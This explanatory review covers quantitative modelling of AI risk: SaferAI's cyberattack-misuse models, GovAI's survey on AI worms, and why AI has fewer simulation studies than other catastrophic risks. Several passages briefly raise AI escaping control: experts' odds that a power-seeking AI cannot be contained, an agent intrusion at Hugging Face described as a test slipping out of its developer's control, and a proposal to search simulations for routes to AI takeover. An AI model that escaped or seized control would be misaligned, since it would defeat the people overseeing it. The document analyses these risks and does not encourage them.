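*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, applies the step-by-step approach to a more familiar harm, cyberattacks. It models nine kinds of attack, from amateur email fraud to espionage by the most capable states. It estimates the yearly economic damage from each kind by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

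The model splits an attack's probability of success into a probability for each step, using steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. A ransomware group, for instance, must get into a network, run its software there and encrypt the victim's files. In the model, an attack succeeds only if every included step does.

A baseline version describes attackers who get no useful help from AI, and draws on police reports, security companies' data and past cases. To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues use the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. An expert estimates what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Murray and colleagues compare the baseline with versions in which attackers have the best AI of October 2025 or an AI that can solve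 every task.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, because that alone required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. The experts discussed their answers and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the estimates by role-playing five invented experts, and one human expert checked the estimates for implausible values.

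In each run, the program picks one expert and draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges. This avoids the main fault in Bates's sampling, which combined one expert's optimism about one step with another's pessimism about the next.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage. The largest relative increase was in email fraud. An AI that could solve every benchmark task raised the expected damage further. No single factor drove the increase across scenarios.

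The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where AI seemed to reduce the damage. Claude's stated reason was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the difference between a mean and a typical value. For quantities such as damage, the models use the formula

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

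Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $10 million but could be anywhere from $5 million to $100 million, which gives a mean of about $24 million. If Claude estimates that with AI the most likely damage is $12 million, within a range of $8 million to $16 million, the mean is $12 million. The calculated risk has halved even though the most likely damage has risen by a fifth, only because the new range has no long upper tail. Murray and colleagues report that Claude often gave ranges that were too narrow and symmetrical.

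In the ransomware scenario, where both gave estimates, Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times Claude's. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

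The human experts' own estimates were also very uncertain. Their mean was higher than at least three quarters of the draws because, as in the three-step example, a minority of very bad cases raised it.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve, and both assumptions make the increase look larger. On the other hand, their models leave out entirely new kinds of attack.

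GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) applies a similar breakdown to self-spreading malware that destroys data. In a pilot survey, security experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI enabling much more powerful attacks was widely available. GovAI warns that the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary. The survey result also doesn't show how likely such AI is to become available.

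### When every input is a judgement

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI paper, argues that the first AI risk models must rely heavily on expert judgement because there are few precedents, and notes that nuclear regulators also use expert judgement. Simulation can still be useful with such inputs.

Monte Carlo simulation can show which uncertainties matter most. In Bates's analysis, the step that best separated low-risk from high-risk chains was whether humanity could contain an AI that was trying to gain power. Self-described experts put the chance that containment would fail at about three in four, while other respondents put it at about one in two. That makes containment a good subject for further research. In SaferAI's models, by contrast, the four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so resolving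 any one of them would still leave the total uncertain. These rankings reflect how much respondents disagree, so if they all shared the same mistaken belief about a step, the simulation would show little uncertainty about it.

Simulation can also expose inconsistent judgements. Claude sometimes predicted less damage from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though its instructions said this AI could also solve all the easier ones. One human expert, who had apparently ignored the baseline, gave an estimate for AI-assisted attackers that was only a third of it. An analyst can send such answers back for correction, although consistent answers may still be wrong.

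More draws can't make up for missing evidence about the inputs. If each step's probability in the three-step example were equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent, instead of 10 or 90, the mean would stay the same, but the share of draws below 1 percent would fall from a half to an eighth. Bates's claim that we probably live in a low-risk world depends on this kind of spread in the inputs.

Researchers could measure AI's effect on some steps in a cyberattack instead of relying on judgement, for example by comparing how often attackers succeed in a test network with and without AI. Murray and colleagues would prefer such experiments where they are affordable, but the experiments can only test AI systems that already exist. Testing Carlsmith's last two premises this way would require letting an AI try to disempower humanity.

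## Why AI has fewer simulation studies than climate, epidemics and nuclear war

AI seems to have less simulation work than other large risks, though that depends on what one counts. Paz calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance. A lack of data may help explain the gap. Murray and colleagues had to ask experts for many of the numbers in their cyberattack models, whereas health agencies collect comparable numbers during an epidemic.

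### How large the gap is

No published study seems to count simulations of AI, climate change, epidemics and nuclear war on the same basis. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) comes closest, reviewing 67 published claims about the probability of catastrophes across 13 kinds of hazard. Researchers had adapted large existing models to study catastrophic pandemics, climate change and asteroid impacts. One study, for example, used a model of pandemic influenza to examine the effects of a modern Spanish flu. The review lists no such work on AI, and every source on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. Its notes identify at least ten sources on pandemics and at least three on AI.

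The review covers attempts to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, so it is evidence of a gap only in that kind of work. It leaves out race models that take the probability of disaster as given, and it predates most simulations of AI.

Beard and colleagues point out that most large models in other fields, including those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), are not designed to study catastrophes. A catastrophic result from such a model is an outlier, which some experts take seriously and others dismiss as a failure of the model. Counting all climate simulations would therefore exaggerate how thoroughly scientists have simulated a climate catastrophe.

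Counts also depend on whether each run or a whole series is treated as one study. Climate researchers run the same experiments on many models and store the results in shared databases. Epidemic forecast hubs collect new predictions from many teams, often every week. Bank regulators regularly repeat stress tests, which calculate whether banks would survive an imagined recession. The same problem arises for AI, since Chupilkin's single paper covers 320 games, and RAND has held hundreds of crisis exercises but published reports on only some of them.

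Climate researchers routinely compare their models with one another, and epidemic forecasters compare their forecasts with what happened. Work on AI has no established equivalent. Modellers of AI progress don't even forecast the same event. The AI Futures Project predicts when an automated coder will arrive, Kwa predicts when AI will do 99 percent of AI research, and Davidson's 2023 model ends when AI can do all cognitive tasks.

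However, the number of AI studies has grown quickly. In 2020, Han and colleagues could cite only two formal models of an AI race, the 2013 model and their own. In February 2025, *Agency in the Age of AI* reported no known agent-based model of the harms from generative AI tools, although simulations of AI races already existed. The wargames by Payne and Chupilkin, the insurance market by Yuan and colleagues, Gan's pause agreement and the laboratory race all followed in 2026, as did *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, which uses LLM agents to simulate how AI systems are evaluated. Much of this growth comes from small teams using language models. The lack of shared experiments and regular scoring is now a bigger gap than the number of studies.

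### The missing event and the missing mechanism

The table compares AI with four other risks on features that might explain the gap.

| Risk | Full-scale past case | Understanding of the mechanism | Main decision-makers | Who requires or pays for regular modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic climate change | No | Good for the physics, poor for the economic damage | Governments and whole populations | Governments |
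| Pandemics | Yes | Good for how diseases spread, weaker for how people react | Governments and whole populations | Health agencies |
| Nuclear war | No | Good for the weapons, poor for how a war would start | A few governments | Armed forces |
| Banking crises | Yes | Partial | Banks, investors and depositors | Regulators |
| AI catastrophe | No | Poor | A few companies and governments | No regular public programme |

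The most obvious explanation is that there is no past case to study. *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of Seth Baum's reply to Beard and colleagues, notes that the most severe catastrophes have never happened. Researchers therefore can't calculate their probability from records of past events.

But nuclear war also lacks a full-scale case, and military planners have simulated it in war games since the 1950s. In 1983, a team that included the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated how smoke from burning cities could cool the climate. Beard and colleagues also describe estimates of the probability of nuclear war. One multiplies the probabilities of four steps leading from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis to nuclear war. Another uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of events that could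 cause it.

Nuclear modellers could simulate a full-scale nuclear war, though none had happened, partly because they had measurements of its components. Test explosions showed what a weapon does, volcanic eruptions showed how particles in the air affect temperature, and false alarms showed how warning systems fail.

Near misses are especially useful for estimating the risk of rare events. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid strike with a true probability of 0.4 percent a year. There is a 67 percent chance that no such strike happens in a century, in which case a researcher who counted only strikes would estimate the risk at zero. A researcher who also counted asteroids that passed close to the Earth could make a more accurate estimate.

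AI researchers are starting to collect data of this kind. They can measure how well an AI system performs some steps of a cyberattack, and the intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face showed how a test can get out of its developer's control. Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race experiment is a rare attempt to check an AI race model against people's behaviour. The lack of a past event to study is therefore a weaker excuse for not modelling AI than it was ten years ago.

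The lack of an agreed mechanism is harder to overcome. Epidemiologists agree that infected people infect others, and their standard equations express this, even when they disagree about how fast a new virus will spread. AI risk researchers have no standard equation for a catastrophe. They disagree about whether it would come from misuse, an accident or an AI system seeking power, and their models differ on whether it would ruin one developer or all of them.

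Modellers can't reuse the games built for climate policy unchanged. Han and colleagues explain that players in those games are reluctant to contribute to a target that would protect them all, and everyone is at risk if they miss it. In an AI race, the winner also gains a large advantage over the others, so a player may want to move fast in order to win.

Disagreement about how AI would cause harm explains the lack of a standard model better than it explains the small number of models. Experts also disagree about how a nuclear war would start, yet nuclear war has more simulation studies. When experts disagree, researchers can model each theory and see where the predictions differ.

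### Few decision-makers and fast change

Agent-based models are most useful for large populations. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) compares society to a flock of starlings, whose movements emerge as each bird reacts to its neighbours. Individual quirks also tend to cancel out in a large group. If each of 10,000 companies independently has a 50 percent chance of skipping a safety test, the share that skips it will usually be between 49 and 51 percent. With only three companies, there is a 25 percent chance that all three make the same choice, and one unusual chief executive could decide the outcome.

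The small number of AI developers is a good reason to doubt the results of a simulation with a hundred interchangeable ones. It doesn't rule out simulation, because other methods suit small groups. Nuclear planners, who also faced a problem with few decision-makers, used wargames. Some questions about AI do involve large populations, including whether people trust AI products and whether ordinary firms buy insurance before using them.

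A more practical difficulty is that AI changes quickly. By the time researchers design a wargame, run it and publish the results, the language models in it may be out of date, as happened with Rivera and colleagues' wargame. Growth models also go out of date. In one comparison, the AI Futures Project's new model moved the predicted date of one milestone by five years.

Epidemics change quickly too, because viruses mutate and people alter their behaviour, but forecasters update their models as new cases and deaths are reported. AI modellers have no comparable stream of public data on how much AI speeds up research or how much developers spend on safety. Models of incentives go out of date more slowly. Researchers still extend the 2013 race model because its central trade-off between speed and safety doesn't depend on any particular AI system.

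### Secrecy, money and research habits

Some simulation work on AI is private, such as RAND's unpublished runs, and companies may hold exercises that outsiders never hear about. The published record is therefore a poor measure of how much simulation takes place. Secrecy can't explain a real shortage, though, since armed forces played many nuclear wargames in secret. AI companies also have the best data for growth models. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, had to use a speedup reported by Anthropic's own engineers.

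Funding and legal duties explain the difference better. Banks take part in stress tests because regulators require them to. Health agencies pay for epidemic forecasts, and governments pay for climate models. AI has no comparable programme of regular public modelling, although public bodies support some individual projects, such as RAND's exercises in Europe.

Such support matters because the best methods require substantial resources. Beard and colleagues rated ten ways of estimating the probability of a catastrophe. They rated the adaptation of large-scale models high for rigour, treatment of uncertainty and usefulness, but very low for accessibility, which includes the time and expertise a research group needs. They rated simple "toy" models high for accessibility and low for everything else.

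Baum argued in his reply that rigour trades off against accessibility. According to an online post, *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, Beard and colleagues accepted this but answered that researchers on existential risk could easily improve on both. Their 2020 review supports this answer. For example, a few hours of training can help most people judge how uncertain their own estimates are, but few of the people who published estimates of existential risk reported having had any.

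The work on AI is consistent with a shortage of money. Gan is the sole author of two simulation papers, and Kwa built his growth model in about 15 hours. GATE, which models the whole economy, is an exception and came from a research institute with its own staff.

However, funding may itself depend on a past disaster. American and European regulators began requiring regular stress tests of large banks only after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments funded nuclear simulations without a full-scale nuclear war having occurred, but they had seen the effects of the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. An AI accident with many victims might lead governments to fund simulations sooner than any argument about probabilities would.

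Research habits may also play a part. In the 2020 review, 45 percent of the sources across all hazards relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to a specific model, data or analytical argument. Beard and colleagues think concern for reputation discourages better practice, because researchers look less credible when they admit uncertainty, and their arguments are easier to attack when they set out every step. This could discourage simulations in particular, since a simulation sets out more steps than an essay.

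Yet researchers from the same community wrote the 2013 race model, designed Intelligence Rising and turned Carlsmith's argument into a Monte Carlo simulation. A preference for conceptual argument results at least partly from the other obstacles, because a small group can produce arguments without data.

Nuclear war is the most useful comparison for weighing these explanations. Like an AI catastrophe, a full-scale nuclear war has never happened and would involve few decision-makers. But its components could be measured, and governments were willing to pay for simulations. Those two differences are therefore the most likely reasons AI has fewer simulation studies.

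### The case for more simulation

Paz bases the case on the difference between complicated and complex systems. A jet engine is complicated, but an engineer can predict what it will do by studying its parts. A market is complex because the people in it react to one another and to any new rule. Paz argues that governments treat AI as merely complicated when they sort AI systems into fixed risk classes, and that they should instead treat each policy as a hypothesis, test it in a simulation and revise it as they learn.

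Jonas and colleagues make a similar complaint about Threshold 2030, a conference where economists considered how AI might replace workers. The economists paid less attention to how the economy might reorganise, for example if many people started tiny businesses with AI instead of looking for jobs. A simulation in which people can respond might reveal such a change.

A simulation may not capture society's complexity, and if small changes to a rule can have large effects, as Paz says, so can small errors in a model. People have also long hoped to find laws of society as reliable as those of physics. In *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) trace this hope to the nineteenth-century philosopher Auguste Comte and observe that each new computational method, most recently large language models, revives it.

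Jonas and colleagues think realistic simulations are close and are building a policy simulator. They cite a 2005 accident in the online game World of Warcraft, when a programming error let a disease spread among the players' characters. Some players rushed to heal others, some kept away and some infected others on purpose. The episode shows that people do things that simple epidemic equations leave out. But the players were real people, so the episode is not evidence that simulated people would behave the same way.

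They also cite a study that gave LLM agents transcripts of interviews with 1,052 people and had the agents predict how each person would answer a survey. The agents matched people's answers 85 percent as accurately as the people matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. That is impressive for familiar questions, but it is little evidence of how officials or company directors would act in a situation that nobody has faced.

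A more modest argument for simulation is that it can help people choose policies even without realistic simulated people or accurate forecasts. Methods for decision-making under deep uncertainty are meant for problems where experts can't agree on the right model or the probabilities. Analysts run a model under a wide range of assumptions, then look for a policy that does tolerably well under most of them and for the conditions under which it fails.

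The short race modelled by Han and colleagues illustrates the method. Suppose a government has no idea how high the disaster probability is and must decide whether to force every developer to take precautions. With the rule, each developer earns 50 per round. Without it, developers end up skipping precautions if the probability is below 0.78 and taking them if it is higher. The table ignores the small market earnings.

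| Disaster probability | Payoff with the rule | Payoff without the rule | Loss from the worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 75 | 25, with the rule |
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 10, with the rule |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 20, without the rule |
| 0.77 | 50 | 17 | 33, without the rule |
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | None |

Each developer loses at most 25 per round from having the rule and at most 33 from not having it. A government that wants to limit its largest possible mistake would therefore choose the rule, without needing to estimate the probability. A government that was sure the probability was below 0.33 would not choose the rule.

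The example also shows a weakness of the method. If developers care about their total winnings from one race rather than their earnings per round, the rule barely reduces those winnings at any disaster probability. Running the model with different probabilities would not uncover this, because every run measures payoffs per round. Analysts have to vary the model's structure as well as its numbers.

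Jonas and colleagues suggest starting instead from an outcome, such as an AI takeover, and having the computer search for combinations of decisions that lead to it. This could find routes to catastrophe that a single chain of steps, like the one Bates used, leaves out, but only routes that the program's rules allow.

### False precision and influence on policy

Simulations can make a guess look like a measurement. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that experiments on influenza viruses would cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million. Someone who saw only one estimate would not have known how little evidence supported it.

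Officials may be less able than researchers to see that a simulation's results are speculative. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency planning, cites warnings that simulations can give decision-makers misplaced confidence by making speculative results look concrete. It also describes a widening gap between the technical sophistication of these simulations and what public institutions need in order to trust and use them.

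Economists have argued about the same problem in models that combine the climate with the economy. Governments have used these models to put a price on the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck argued that they tell us very little. He thought that modellers arbitrarily chose the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future losses. A loss of $1 trillion in a hundred years counts as about $370 billion today at 1 percent, but less than $8 billion at 5 percent. He also thought that their equations for economic damage had no basis in theory or data, and that the models could not deal with a catastrophe, which he considered the most important possibility.

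Defenders of the models can reply that a government without a model still has to decide how much future losses matter, and will do so without writing the decision down. This is a good reason to use a model to organise an argument, but not a good reason to quote its result as fact.

Pindyck's criticism applies more strongly to AI. In climate-economy models, at least the climate part is based on measured physics. Gan's dates for a pause agreement depend partly on input values chosen without evidence, and GATE's date for full automation depends on a comparison with the human brain.

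A simulation's finding is sometimes just one of its assumptions restated. For instance, part of the rise in adoption that Yuan and colleagues report comes from a rule that favours adoption. Researchers can guard against this by switching off such a rule and reporting how much of the effect remains.

Early models of COVID-19 influenced policy before anyone could validate them. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to slow the virus. The British government announced a lockdown a week later. Critics later pointed out that far fewer people had died, and attacked the quality of the team's old code.

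The death toll was lower than projected, but governments and individuals did act, so it could neither refute nor confirm the projection. The complaint about the code was fairer, because outsiders could not inspect it while ministers were using the results. A researcher from outside the team reran the code that June and obtained very similar results. This answered the suspicion that the original results came from a bug, but did not show that the assumptions were right.

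A government that acted on a simulation of an AI catastrophe would face this problem in a worse form. If no catastrophe followed, supporters could credit the policy and opponents could call the danger imaginary. Epidemiologists could at least check their short-term forecasts within weeks. But waiting for validation can also do harm. In March 2020, infections were doubling every few days, and a government that waited for a better model would have let them keep rising. The sensible precaution is to publish the code and the sensitivity analysis before ministers rely on the results.

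### The problem of validating simulated people

Language models have made simulations of society much easier to build, but not to check. Larooij and Törnberg relate this to the history of agent-based models, which spread quickly in the 1990s and early 2000s, then stalled after 2010. Social scientists had begun to demand that modellers calibrate and validate their work, and many could not. A thorough check takes many runs because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Trying three values for each input gives 243 combinations with five inputs and 59,049 with ten.

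Larooij and Törnberg argue that LLM agents may make simulations harder to validate, even though they seem to answer an old complaint that simulated people follow rules too simple to resemble human behaviour. Nobody can trace exactly why a language model made a choice, and it may choose differently when given the same prompt again. It may also portray members of a social group as stereotypes. Its behaviour can become erratic in situations unlike those in its training data, which is especially serious for AI risk because the situations of most interest have never occurred.

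The published version of their review bases its discouraging verdict on 35 studies. Of these, 22 relied mainly on subjective judgements of whether the simulation was believable, including 15 that relied solely on them. The judges included experts, paid online workers and other language models. In the worst cases, researchers asked a language model whether its own output was plausible.

The other 20 studies used at least some objective evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg consider progress. However, several studies tested something other than what the model was for. For example, a researcher might show that simulated posts read like real ones when the purpose was to explain how opinions spread. A match with a known social pattern may also come from published research in the language model's training data. A simulation that gives the same result when the researcher changes the prompt is stable,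 but it may still be inaccurate.

Simulated people may also be too alike. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists a lack of behavioural diversity among the main concerns about LLM agents, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites criticism that they drift towards an "average persona". In a study of AI races, this could hide the danger. If nine of ten real companies were cautious and one was reckless, ten agents with the average attitude would all be fairly cautious, and the race that the reckless company would have started might never begin in the simulation.

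Some researchers are responding with stricter standards, such as the audits called for in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026). *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* has its own validation protocol, which combines established methods for checking simulations with tests of whether its LLM agents behave coherently. Such checks can expose unreliable results, but by themselves they can't establish that the agents act as real organisations would.

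In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) try to compare predictions about government policy with what happened. They collected 1,233 laws, regulations and similar documents and built a test from cases that people had annotated using public evidence. An AI system predicts whether each policy will pass, which of 34 kinds of organisation or group it will affect, and whether it will help or harm them. A policy can affect organisations that its text never names, as the October 2022 American controls on advanced chip exports affected foreign toolmakers.

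Le and colleagues also tested whether simulation helps. They gave the same evidence to a single language model that considered all the parties together, to separate agents that each played one party, and to agents that could exchange messages. They also trained a smaller model on records of earlier policies. The trained model was the best at predicting who would gain or lose. The agents produced proposals for coalitions, which a researcher can check against the commitments real organisations made.

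So agents that negotiate in a lifelike way don't necessarily predict better than a model that never simulates a negotiation. Le and colleagues scored only policies from 2024 onwards and withheld later events from the evidence, but they acknowledge that a language model may still have read about those events during training. A good score on ordinary legislation also wouldn't show that a simulator could predict how governments would respond to an AI catastrophe, though a poor score would be a strong reason not to use it for that.
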